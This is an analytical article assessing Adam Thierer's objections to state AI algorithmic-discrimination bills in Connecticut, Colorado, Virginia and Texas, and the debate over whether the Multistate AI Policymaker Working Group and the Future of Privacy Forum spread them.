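# Adam Thierer's case against the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group and its algorithmic discrimination bills

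## What was the working group, and what did its members' bills require?

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (MAP-WG) was a forum where American state legislators met to learn about artificial intelligence and coordinate their bills on it. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, started it in 2023, and the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, convened it until February 2025. Several of its leading members sponsored bills against algorithmic discrimination, meaning the use of an AI system that unlawfully treats people differently, or disfavors them, because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Adam Thierer is a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government. In 2024 and 2025 he criticized both the bills and the group, arguing that the group was spreading near-identical,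 European-style regulation from state to state.

FPF brings companies, academics and consumer advocates together to discuss privacy and new technologies. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, said in February 2025 that over 90 percent of FPF's funding comes from the private sector. FPF added his statement to its earlier announcement of the group, Future of Privacy Forum (2024). FPF's staff also wrote some of the most detailed guides to the bills, so those guides come from an organization with a stake in the dispute. The guides mostly match the bill texts and the legislatures' own summaries.

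### From privacy bills to AI bills

The group grew out of work on privacy legislation. Maroney helped create Connecticut's 2022 data privacy law, and while working on it he began exchanging ideas with Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator who was writing a privacy act of his own. IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023) reported his account of this at a conference of privacy professionals. Other legislators joined the conversation, and many states later copied Connecticut's law. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described the AI group as Maroney's attempt to repeat that process. In Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, Maroney explained the effort by saying that the technology industry had told lawmakers "loud and clear" that it disliked a patchwork of state laws.

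By August 2023 he was planning model AI legislation with colleagues in Colorado, New York, Virginia and Minnesota, according to Akin's *Connecticut Senator Discusses Upcoming AI Legislation* (2023). The group first met on September 14. Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states* reported that more than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states took part that autumn and planned to meet online every other week, hear from experts and review existing regulatory frameworks. The meetings were meant to produce a bill template, with aligned definitions, that any state could use as a starting point, according to Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023).

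The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) announced a larger version of the group on October 21, 2024, with over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. That count is weak evidence of agreement among the members. FPF's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* explained that any state legislator, state-level public official or current staff member could join, and that a model bill from some members did not mean the rest endorsed it.

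A bipartisan steering committee of eleven chose the topics and speakers. Maroney, a Democrat, chaired it. The other six Democrats were Rodriguez of Colorado, Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner of Minnesota, Kristen Gonzalez of New York and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. The three Republicans were Shelley Hughes of Alaska, Fiona McFarland of Florida and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas. The eleventh member, Maureen Mahoney, was an official of California's privacy agency.

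The working group alternated between open sessions, where outside experts presented, and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. All sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which here meant that participants did not share the details of a discussion or who had taken which view, even with other FPF staff. The rule encourages candor, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who proposed what.

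FPF called itself a neutral facilitator that helped find speakers and handled administration. It said the group did not aim to advance particular policies, although individual members might file bills or release model drafts. But in a late 2024 open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, about sixty lawmakers from the group wrote that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and planned to release draft models by early January. FPF withdrew the following month, and by April Maroney described the group as "on pause" in Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025).

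### The common design

Maroney's first AI bill for private business, Senate Bill 2, appeared in February 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that he had written it with the interstate group's help. Connecticut's Senate passed it on April 24, but it died in the House. In May 2024, Colorado enacted SB 24-205, a similar bill modeled on Connecticut's, and became the first state with a comprehensive law of this kind. Capriglione published a Texas draft in October. In February 2025, Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 and Maroney released the full text of a new SB 2.

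All of these bills classify AI systems mainly by their use rather than their technical power. They define a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person. A consequential decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's access to, or terms for, things like a job, a loan, housing, schooling, insurance or health care. The bills therefore cover a crude model that scores loan applicants but not a far more capable one that recommends films.

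The most debated question, according to FPF's survey *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), is how much software must contribute to a decision before the law applies. The survey describes a range of standards, from covering any system that "facilitates" a decision to covering only a system that is the "controlling factor". Connecticut's 2024 bill introduced a middle standard, "substantial factor", which Colorado adopted and defined as AI output that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. Neither companies nor civil rights groups much liked the compromise. Companies worried that loose wording would cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools, while civil rights groups expected employers to escape a tight standard by having a person rubber-stamp the software's output.

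Once a system counts as high-risk, both its developer (the company that builds or substantially modifies it) and its deployer (the business that uses it on people) must take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company whose system produces a biased result breaches this duty only if it failed to take sensible precautions. A company that carries out the bill's other duties gets a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, so the state has to show otherwise. California's AB 2930, a rival design, would instead have forbidden the use or sale of a tool once an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination.

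Those other duties make up most of the text. Rice (2024) lists them for the 2024 Connecticut bill in *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*. The developer must give the deployer documentation on intended uses, training data, performance and possible bias. The deployer must keep a risk management policy, write an impact assessment (a review of the system's purpose, its risks of discrimination and the safeguards against them), and tell people before using the system on them. Someone who gets an adverse decision can ask for the reason, correct wrong data and appeal to a human where technically feasible. Only the attorney general can enforce the bill. Nearly all of this is ex ante regulation, meaning that the duties bind a company before anyone has shown any harm.

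### A hiring tool under Virginia's bill

Suppose 500 Virginians apply for jobs at a company that has bought software to score and rank them. In 2025, the Virginia General Assembly passed HB 2094, the *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*. It would have applied to that company from July 1, 2026, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

The act lists "access to employment" among its consequential decisions, but it protects only "consumers", and its definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context. Lawyers at Ogletree, an employment law firm, read these provisions together to mean that the act covers job applicants, because they are looking for work on their own behalf, but might not cover existing employees. That reading seems right, since otherwise the mention of employment would have almost no effect.

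Whether Virginia's act applies then depends on how the company uses the ranking. An AI output is a substantial factor only if it is the "principal basis" of the decision, which means that the company uses it without human review or involvement, or without meaningful consideration by a human. The act therefore applies if the software rejects the bottom 400 applicants and nobody looks at them, but not if a recruiter reads all 500 files and treats the score as one opinion among several. It is less clear whether the act applies if the recruiter glances down the list and clicks "approve". Depending on how the second "or" in the definition is read, either the lack of meaningful consideration is enough to bring the company under the act, or any human involvement is enough to exempt it.

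Assume the act applies. The software's developer must use reasonable care over the risks of discrimination that arise from the tool's intended and contracted uses. Before it sells the tool, it must hand over:

- a statement of what the tool is for
- its known limitations, including any foreseeable risk of discrimination
- an account of how the developer tested the tool and what it did to reduce bias
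- instructions for using and monitoring it
- enough information for the employer to complete an impact assessment

It has 90 days to update these papers after a substantial modification, and it need not reveal trade secrets.

The employer owes reasonable care too. It must run a risk management program that is reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It must complete an impact assessment before it first uses the tool and again before it relies on a significant update, and keep the records for at least three years. It must also tell applicants what the system is for, which personal characteristics it measures, how it measures them and why they are relevant to the job. The act requires this notice when the system "interacts" with a consumer, which a ranking tool that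 works in the background arguably never does. Ogletree's lawyers nonetheless read the duty as covering any consequential decision.

Under the bill, the employer must give rejected applicants reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal only if the decision drew on personal data beyond what they had supplied themselves. An applicant would have these rights if her score included data bought from a broker, but not if the software turned her down based only on her own résumé and answers.

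Apart from real human review, the employer's most likely way to avoid the requirements is an exclusion for systems meant to perform "a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision". The employer could argue that ranking only sorts applications before people assess them. That argument is decent if people then assess every application, but poor if they open only the top hundred, because the ranking is then the only assessment the other applicants get. Some banks and insurers are exempt where other regulators already supervise them. Small employers have no exemption, although the attorney general must consider a company's size when deciding whether to let it fix a violation.

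That chance to fix things lasts 45 days. After that, the attorney general could seek a court order, legal costs, and penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 if the violation was willful. Each violation counts separately, so if a court treated every applicant as one violation, an innocent failure to notify all 500 could cost half a million dollars. The applicants themselves could not sue under the act.

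### The sponsors and their bills

At least four members of the steering committee sponsored bills on this pattern, and Maroney did so twice.

| Bill | Sponsor | When AI's role is large enough | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | James Maroney (D) | Assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Lighter duties for some small deployers |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Robert Rodriguez (D) | Assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Exclusions for insurers under existing state rules and for federally approved systems |
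| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (October 2024 draft) | Giovanni Capriglione (R) | A "contributing factor" | Duties on distributors, banned uses, some private lawsuits |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Michelle Maldonado (D) | The "principal basis" | Nineteen excluded technologies |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2025, April version) | James Maroney (D) | Alters the outcome, with an exception for human involvement | Duties on integrators and on developers of general-purpose models |

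The differences in the third column can determine whether a law covers an employer. Because the recruiter reads every file with the software's score beside it, her employer would fall outside Virginia's act. In Colorado, the same score could still be a substantial factor because it assists the decision and might change it.

As written, Capriglione's draft was the broadest of the five, though he presented it as friendlier to business than Colorado's law. MultiState's *Texas Proposal Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors* listed decisions about food, water, electricity, transportation and elections among those the draft counted as consequential. The draft also prohibited some uses of AI, such as social scoring (rating people on their social behavior), and let consumers appeal an adverse decision even if a human had overseen it. Private parties could sue to stop a violation, which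 the Virginia act did not allow.

Connecticut's two bills are easy to confuse because they share a number and a sponsor. The 2024 bill put its main duties on developers and deployers and would have taken effect in February 2026. The version that came out of committee in April 2025 moved the start of those duties to October 2026 and added "integrators", companies that build someone else's high-risk system into their own product. It also required developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), and required companies to notify the attorney general after discovering that a system had discriminated against at least 1,000 consumers. It offered human review of an adverse decision only if the decision rested on inaccurate personal data, whereas the 2024 bill had offered it for adverse decisions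 in general. A month later the Senate removed the duty of care and the impact assessments and kept little of the original design beyond notice, explanation, correction and appeal.

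## Were Thierer's objections to the bills sound?

Thierer was right that the bills used unclear terms and would burden small businesses. He was also right that their sponsors had borrowed from Europe, but he overstated how much, and he wrongly described Virginia's bill as a permit system. His claim that existing law already covers the harm is true, but it does not address the complaint that people rarely find out when software has discriminated against them.

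Thierer made much the same case in several states. He began with Colorado in May 2024 and turned to the Texas draft that October. In early 2025 he testified against the Virginia and Connecticut bills and urged Governor Youngkin to veto Virginia's.

### The European model

In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, Thierer (2025) told a Virginia House subcommittee on January 27 that the bill was "essentially modelled after E.U. AI policy". His main complaint was that European rules make companies deal with possible harms before anyone has suffered one, which he argued treats innovators as "guilty until proven innocent". He had said the same of the Texas draft in the R Street Institute's *Texas Should Reject the European Path Toward AI Regulation*, where he likened its duties to the "prior conformity assessments" of the EU AI Act.

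The best evidence for a resemblance comes from Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Thierer cited. In February 2025, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball printed passages from the EU AI Act and Virginia's bill side by side. The EU AI Act exempts a system from high-risk status if its purpose is to perform a narrow procedural task, to improve the result of finished human work, to detect patterns in past decisions, or to prepare for an assessment. Virginia's bill has the same four exemptions in the same order and nearly the same words, which cannot be chance. Ball also compared the impact assessments, which match less closely. Both must cover how the deployer will use the system and what could go wrong, but the European version covers harm in general and Virginia's covers only discrimination. Ball called these provisions "not precisely the same".

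The passage in Virginia's bill that most closely matches the EU AI Act, however, sets out exemptions for companies. The EU act exempts pattern-detecting software only if it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Virginia's bill left out that condition. Connecticut's 2025 bill had the same exemptions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy, supported the bill but wanted them deleted, arguing in its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025) that they made little sense in a state without Europe's strong privacy law.

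Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the fullest comparison in CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*. She found more borrowing than the four exemptions. Virginia's drafters appeared to have "cribbed" their rules on labeling AI-generated content, and the idea of a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law. That second debt is unsurprising in bills from legislators who had started out in privacy law. But Caroli concluded that the differences were much larger:

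| | Virginia HB 2094 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 6,000 words | Almost 90,000 words |
| What has to comply | Developers and deployers | Developers, deployers, importers and distributors, plus each high-risk product |
| Duties on developers | Two | Ten, plus nine requirements for each system |
| Duties on deployers | Three | Four |
| Enforcement | The attorney general | National authorities that can inspect without notice and pull products from the market |
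| Fines | $1,000 to $10,000 for intentional violations, less for others | Up to €15 million |

Whether a law regulates products or organizations makes a large practical difference. A company with ten high-risk systems must make all ten meet European technical requirements on accuracy, logging and cybersecurity. Virginia's bill had no such requirements, but the company would still have needed documents for each system, so it would have saved more on engineering than on paperwork.

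Some of Caroli's other contrasts are weaker than they look. A short law can be burdensome, and because Virginia's fines were per violation, 1,500 intentional violations at the maximum rate would have cost $15 million. Still, she seems right that the European rules are stricter overall. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, which had no obvious stake in the argument, also described them as stricter in *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*.

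Thierer's comparison works better for Texas. The law firm Orrick described the early bill's risk-based approach as "modeled after the EU AI Act" in *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), and Ball noted that the bill borrowed heavily from the EU's list of banned uses. After Youngkin's veto, the R Street Institute described the whole family of bills more accurately, as combining parts of the EU AI Act with the Biden administration's approach to AI.

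Thierer also argued that rules of this kind had ruined Europe's technology industry. He pointed out that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American and only two are European. The EU AI Act was new when he wrote, so it cannot have caused that gap. The GDPR is a more plausible cause, but most of the American companies were already giants when it took effect in 2018.

### Distributors and permits

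Thierer told the Virginia subcommittee that developers, deployers and "distributors" would have to wait while officials interpreted the bill's terms "as part of a highly politicized permitting process".

Thierer had grounds for mentioning distributors. As introduced in January, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) defined a distributor as a business, other than the developer, that makes an AI system available in the market. A distributor with reason to think that a high-risk system broke the rules had to withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. On the day Thierer testified, a General Assembly committee proposed a substitute without that definition, and the bill that passed put duties only on developers and deployers.

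The permitting claim was wrong from the start. Under the introduced bill, a company wrote its own impact assessment. The attorney general could demand to see it if it was relevant to an investigation, but no official had to approve the assessment or the product. The final bill also left the assessment to the company. The January 27 substitute came closest to official approval, giving deployers a legal presumption of reasonable care only if an auditor identified by the attorney general had examined the system. A company could still have used its system without the audit, and the final bill dropped the audit provision.

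Thierer also objected to language about releasing only products "in the public interest". Virginia's bill, as introduced, uses that phrase only in exemptions, such as one for public health work. The Texas draft would have created a council to keep AI development "safe, ethical, and in the public interest", so he may have carried the objection over from there.

The mistake about permits matters because a permit delays a product until an official acts, while a self-assessment delays it only until the company has done the work. Virginia's bill forbade companies to sell or use a high-risk system before the paperwork was complete, and Thierer could have objected to that. Instead, R Street wrote after the veto that under such rules officials decide "which AI innovations are allowed to go to market".

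### Existing law

In the Texas post, Thierer called discrimination "already flatly illegal" under state and federal law, and he repeated the phrase in Virginia and Connecticut. The bills' wording supports him. Virginia's definition of algorithmic discrimination covers only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so what counts depends on other laws. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) later quoted to Congress the Massachusetts attorney general's office's 2024 advice that existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI as they would to anything else.

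EPIC answered that people cannot use those laws if they do not know what happened to them. It told Connecticut's legislators that residents had no way to know whether a company had used AI to decide about their job, home or loan. Even those who knew had no right to learn how much the company had relied on the software, which personal data it had processed, or how it checked for bias.

Suppose a hiring tool rejects women at twice the rate of equally qualified men. Each woman sees only her own rejection. The pattern appears only in the records of all the applicants, which the employer or its supplier holds. For an impact assessment, the employer must record the risk, the safeguards, the input data, the performance measures and the plan for monitoring after launch, all before using the tool. If the attorney general investigates later, the document is evidence of what the employer knew and when.

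That adds to existing law, but it has limits. The list in Virginia's introduced bill did not require employers to compare results by sex or race, so a careless employer could have filled in every item and missed the pattern. The rejected women would not have seen the assessment either. The notice that the employer was using AI and the explanation of an adverse decision would have helped them directly, and a state could require those without requiring assessments.

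Both sides' examples show how much depends on whether people can find out how an algorithm affected them. EPIC cited a woman who lost an apartment because of an AI-generated score, and sued. She did not need a new AI law to do so, which supports Thierer's case, but she did need to know about the score. Ball, who opposed the bills, described hospital software trained on past spending on patients. Because less money had been spent on black patients, the software recommended less care for them, and no patient could have worked that out from her own treatment.

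Companies were already using software to screen tenants and job applicants, so Thierer's description of the harms as speculative, involving technologies not yet "widely deployed", does not fit these uses. It is much less clear how often such software discriminates. Ball cited a Washington Post survey that found eight false arrests from faulty facial recognition, but Virginia's bill did not cover arrests. EPIC relied on news reports, lawsuits and a survey in which 72 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with AI having a role in job interviews. None of this evidence gives a rate of discrimination in hiring, lending or housing.

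EPIC also thought the Connecticut bill was weaker than existing law in one respect, because it required only reasonable care, while civil rights statutes forbid discrimination outright. It feared, too, that the presumption in favor of companies with complete paperwork would confuse courts in ordinary discrimination cases. EPIC therefore shared some of Thierer's unease about adding a new law to existing ones, though it wanted to fix the problem with a full ban on discrimination.

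### Vague terms

Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, found phrases such as "high-risk", "substantial factor", "consequential decisions" and "reasonable care" too open-ended. Some of these are clearer than he allowed. American courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for well over a century, and Virginia's bill listed the kinds of decision that counted as consequential. If a company followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, the law would also presume that its systems met the related requirements.

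The term "substantial factor" is a problem because its scope is unclear. Ball gave the example of an employer who promotes a job listing on social media, where the platform's algorithms might show it mainly to young people. He said nobody really knew whether AI would then be a substantial factor in an employment decision, or whether the employer would have to do an impact assessment. The definition of AI was also loose. Caroli pointed out that Virginia and Colorado had taken theirs from the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) but left out a sentence about systems' varying autonomy, and so risked covering decades-old software.

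EPIC wanted a bill passed and Thierer did not, but both found the definitions unclear, so they probably were. EPIC worried that an employer could call résumé screening a "narrow procedural task" and ignore the law. There was a precedent in New York City, which requires bias audits of some hiring software. Researchers checked 391 employers there and found that fewer than 20 had posted the required audits or notices. They attributed this partly to definitions that let companies decide whether the law applied to them. Thierer wrote only about the risk of vague terms catching companies, but in New York they seem to have let many companies avoid the law.

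### What the bills would have cost

Opponents of Virginia's bill used three cost figures, and none of them is a good estimate of what businesses would have paid.

Thierer cited a cost to the state of $425,475 a year for two lawyers and an investigator, the minimum the attorney general's office estimated it would need. He predicted that the number of staff would grow. But some public spending is hard to avoid under any approach, including his own. One of the bills he preferred, HB 2411 on AI fraud, also needed money for extra staff, according to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025).

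The second figure came from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that opposed the bill. R Street reported the coalition's estimate of compliance costs for AI developers as "nearly $30 million," while CIO Dive reported it as $290 million. The estimate is of little use because the two reports differ tenfold and R Street did not explain how it was calculated.

Ball supplied the third. He cited a study by the Center for European Policy Studies, which estimated that the EU AI Act could typically add 5 to 15 percent to a company's spending on AI, and at most 17 percent. He offered this as a rough guide to the cost of the American bills and noted that the study predated ChatGPT, so the spread of general-purpose models might raise the cost. But the EU law put far heavier duties on developers. And because Virginia's main duties applied only to high-risk uses, applying the percentage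 to all of a company's AI spending would exaggerate the bill's cost.

Ball expected lawsuits to add to the expense, but he was wrong to name Virginia as a state where anyone would be able to sue. Virginia's bill ruled out private suits from the day it was introduced. That also weakens the warning of "frivolous litigation" in the letter that Thierer and a colleague sent to Youngkin for the R Street Institute (2025). A company's own assessment might still have become evidence in a suit under older civil rights law.

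The argument about small firms does not depend on any of these totals. Writing a risk policy costs a company of ten people a much larger share of its revenue than it costs Amazon. Thierer quoted an analyst at a venture capital firm who said some startups do not have a full-time lawyer. In the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, he had worried especially about open-source software developers.

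Virginia's bill made less allowance for small businesses as it moved through the legislature. The introduced version called for a deployer's risk program to be reasonable given the deployer's size and the program's cost. The version the General Assembly passed tied that program less closely to outside standards but dropped the references to size and cost.

Caroli, who rejected the European comparison, agreed with Thierer here. She thought the bill put too much on deployers, who usually know less about AI than the companies that sell it, and asked readers to imagine a public school working through the fifty pages of ISO/IEC 42001. Her example is poor because the bill did not apply to government bodies, but a small landlord or private clinic would have had the same trouble. Such a business could have avoided this burden through real human review, which is easier with thirty applicants than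 with thirty thousand.

### Contested ideas of equity

In his Colorado analysis, Thierer agreed with Governor Jared Polis's complaint that the state's new law regulated the results of AI systems "regardless of intent". The criticism later became more political. Pluribus News quoted him warning of a "woke AI train" in the states. In the summer of 2025, the R Street Institute called the bills "DEI-inspired" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion) and traced them to the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

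The legal idea at issue is disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effects on protected groups, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Many conservatives dislike the idea, but the Supreme Court accepted it in employment law as early as 1971. Virginia's definition covered only "unlawful" impact, so the bill adopted whatever standard existing law set. Thierer could hardly argue both that the bills merely repeated civil rights law and that they added a new theory of equality to it.

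One clause in Virginia's bill gives the charge more support. Under it, widening an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as discrimination. The legislature plainly viewed diversity efforts favorably. But the clause did not require them, and it covered who may apply rather than who gets the job.

A better version of the objection is that companies required to look for discrimination in advance have a reason to adjust their software until different groups get similar results, even where no court would have found anything unlawful. A paperwork duty could thus extend the practical reach of disparate impact without changing the legal rule. This is plausible, but Thierer gave no example of it.

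### The Utah alternative

Thierer wanted states to enforce the laws they had and fill gaps as they found them. For a broader AI law, he recommended Utah's S.B. 149 of 2024, which created a form of regulatory sandbox called a "learning laboratory." Companies in it work with state officials on new uses of AI and can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" to reduce their regulatory risk while they experiment. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, based a template on the Utah law. Under the template, the state would also inventory how AI is used there and look for harms that current law fails to prevent.

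The inventory is the most useful part of the plan, because "fill gaps later" works only if someone is looking for the gaps. Companies enter a sandbox by choice, usually because an existing rule is in their way, and a rejected job applicant would not learn from it why software had turned her down. A sandbox is also compatible with the duties Thierer opposed. The Texas draft he attacked contained one, which he praised, and Virginia's bill as introduced exempted testing in one.

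Thierer also did not oppose every rule that applies in advance. He told Virginia's legislators that HB 2554, which required clear labels on AI-generated content, was at least more focused than HB 2094. In his September 2025 statement to Congress, he asked for a federal law to stop states from requiring AI audits and impact assessments while leaving them free to punish harmful uses afterward, but he was open to new federal transparency requirements. Requiring companies to tell people about automated decisions and explain them would address much of EPIC's complaint at a lower cost than the full set of duties.

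Thierer called the rewritten Texas bill a "sensible course correction" in comments to Pluribus News, although some of its rules on content moderation still bothered him. The enacted law has a higher "intent" standard for proving algorithmic bias, according to DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). That standard is little help against the hospital software Ball described, because its makers may not have intended any bias.

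## Did the working group and the Future of Privacy Forum spread the bills?

State legislators openly coordinated their bills, and by January 2025 some shared a template. There is much less evidence that FPF steered them, although it supported Connecticut's bill more warmly than a neutral facilitator would have.

Different people made these claims, though critics tended to combine them. The legislators said they were coordinating. Thierer argued that the working group was giving states a bill to copy. In a March 25, 2025 analysis for the R Street Institute, he described Virginia's bill as one of many "similarly worded bills pushed by" the group, and said "copycat bills" were pending in about a dozen states. That analysis did not mention FPF. Thierer had used social media in January to question FPF's role, but Dean Ball made the fuller case against it in February, and Senator Ted Cruz took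 up that case in April.

### The shared template

The legislators' open letter of December 2024, which IAPP published, had 62 signers from 32 states, including nine of the eleven steering committee members. The signers wrote that privacy law should be the basis of AI policy, that people have a right to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and that humans must be able to oversee important systems. They did not commit to a duty of reasonable care or to impact assessments. They promised draft models, but with the same disclaimer about endorsement as FPF's guide to the group. One signer was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of California's rival AB 2930. The letter is therefore good evidence that the legislators were cooperating, but not that they agreed on a text.

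Maroney was more definite, saying in Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority* (2024) that the group would unveil a model bill early the next month and hold a public forum on January 13. The forum took place on January 27. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group*, speakers would comment on Capriglione's Texas bill and on a "High-Risk AI" framework based on the work of Maroney and Rodriguez.

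Written accounts from two of the speakers show that the framework was separate from Connecticut's own bill. In *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, Abbate (2025), speaking for a software trade association, discussed "the model legislation and the CT variation" and then objected to Connecticut's additions, such as rules on labeling AI-generated content. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025) lists the Texas bill, the Connecticut bill and a multistate framework for other lawmakers to use. Thierer was therefore right that some members of the group were preparing a bill for reuse.

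It is less clear whether they ever published the framework. FPF's notice of the forum included a web address for the Texas bill but not for the framework. Thierer, Ball and Cruz all criticized the bills after the forum, but none of them quoted the framework or showed which states had copied it.

The template also came too late to explain Colorado's law or Capriglione's draft, both from 2024. *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025), by the legislation tracker MultiState, had already counted 11 similar bills in seven states, including Virginia's, in the first weeks of January. MultiState reported that the working group's members had reached a consensus on the core of the Colorado and Connecticut bills through regular video calls, and planned to introduce such bills in at least a dozen states. The group therefore probably helped spread the text, but Colorado's law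 was public, and a legislator who had never joined a call could have copied it.

The bills can fairly be called "similarly worded", but the online magazine UnHerd went too far in calling them "almost identical", because they differed on how large a part AI had to play in a decision. Ball himself complained in Hyperdimensional that the bills "vary considerably between states". It is also not unusual for legislators to copy a template. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) had made one from the Utah law that Thierer recommended.

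The sponsors defended the cooperation or stressed their own work. Maroney told Pluribus News that states could agree on concepts and definitions early and each legislator could still tailor the bill to their state. In Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025*, Capriglione called his draft "a uniquely Texan framework" and said more than 300 industry experts and others had contributed. He may well have consulted that many people, but he did not write the bill from scratch, since Abbate told the working group that it largely aligned with Colorado's law.

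Michelle Maldonado, the Virginia sponsor, called her bill a balancing act between views that were "often diametrically opposed", according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). The final version tried to accommodate both business and consumer groups. This explains why the bill changed during the session, but not where its original text came from.

### The case against FPF

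On January 24, 2025, Thierer asked FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about FPF's role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky replied that FPF was a "neutral facilitator", according to a news report excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*.

The same day, UnHerd reported that FPF had federal funding of $1 million from the State Department, $500,000 from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and $200,000 from the Department of Energy. It also reported that FPF had just removed from its website phrases about promoting equity and advancing President Biden's executive order on AI. UnHerd argued that the Biden administration had funded groups that were now pushing the administration's ideas about discrimination into state law, even in Republican states.

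In Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced one of the bills, and that the bills often used identical language. He added that FPF's staff had written supportive op-eds and that legislators had publicly thanked them. He also noted FPF's prominent presence in Europe and concluded that its role was, in many ways, to help export European technology regulation to American states. He admitted that it was "impossible to say who 'led'" the creation of the bills, but he claimed that FPF had not been entirely neutral.

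Some of this evidence is weak. Four of the ten legislators on the committee came from Alaska, Florida and Minnesota, and none of those states appears in Ball's list of states considering such bills or in the longer list that Pluribus News published in March. Identical language shows that the bills had a common source, but the source could have been Maroney's bill or Colorado's law. An organization that studies privacy law has an obvious reason to work in Europe, whether or not it wants Americans to adopt European rules.

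The op-eds are better evidence. When Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's first bill in April 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* quoted Tatiana Rice, its deputy director for U.S. legislation, calling the bill "groundbreaking". She looked forward to working with Maroney and others to "build upon and refine this framework". While the bill awaited a vote in the House, Rice (2024) wrote in the Connecticut Mirror that it could set a standard for other states, and ended by asking whether Connecticut would "seize its opportunity". FPF later said in its guide to the working group that it typically did not endorse specific proposals. Rice did not tell legislators how to vote, but her op-ed made it clear that she wanted the bill to pass.

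In its 2024 survey of state AI bills, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) said it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". FPF also reviewed offers from outside experts before passing them to the steering committee, which gave it some influence over what legislators heard. Its senior vice president for policy, John Verdi, gave opening remarks at both sessions of the January forum.

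But the group's chair selected the speakers for that forum, some of them by lottery, and they had different agendas. Eight of the fifteen came from technology companies or their trade associations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Workday. The others included the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, and several consumer and civil liberties groups. If FPF was using such events to promote one text, it was also giving critics of that text a chance to speak.

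### FPF's reply and withdrawal

Polonetsky answered on February 25, in a statement that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) added to its announcement of the group. He denied that FPF worked to import European-style regulation, and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in the United States. He said lawmakers drove the group's agenda and discussions. He also said the group was bipartisan and helped prevent a confusing patchwork of state laws.

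Polonetsky said the government grants supported training on cross-border data flows and work on privacy-enhancing technologies, and that FPF had neither sought nor received grant money for the multistate group or any other work on state legislation. He also said FPF had played no role in the Texas bill and had taken no position on it. Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank once led by Brooke Rollins, President Trump's agriculture secretary. Polonetsky nevertheless withdrew FPF from the working group because he did not want misperceptions about the group to affect how people saw FPF.

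His answer on the grants is fairly convincing. The group first met in September 2023, five months before FPF received the NSF and Energy Department grants, and the NSF project was about sharing and analyzing data while preserving privacy. A grant for one project can free up money for another, but the critics offered no evidence that this happened. His account of the Texas bill is consistent with Capriglione's, although FPF had helped run a public forum on that bill a month earlier.

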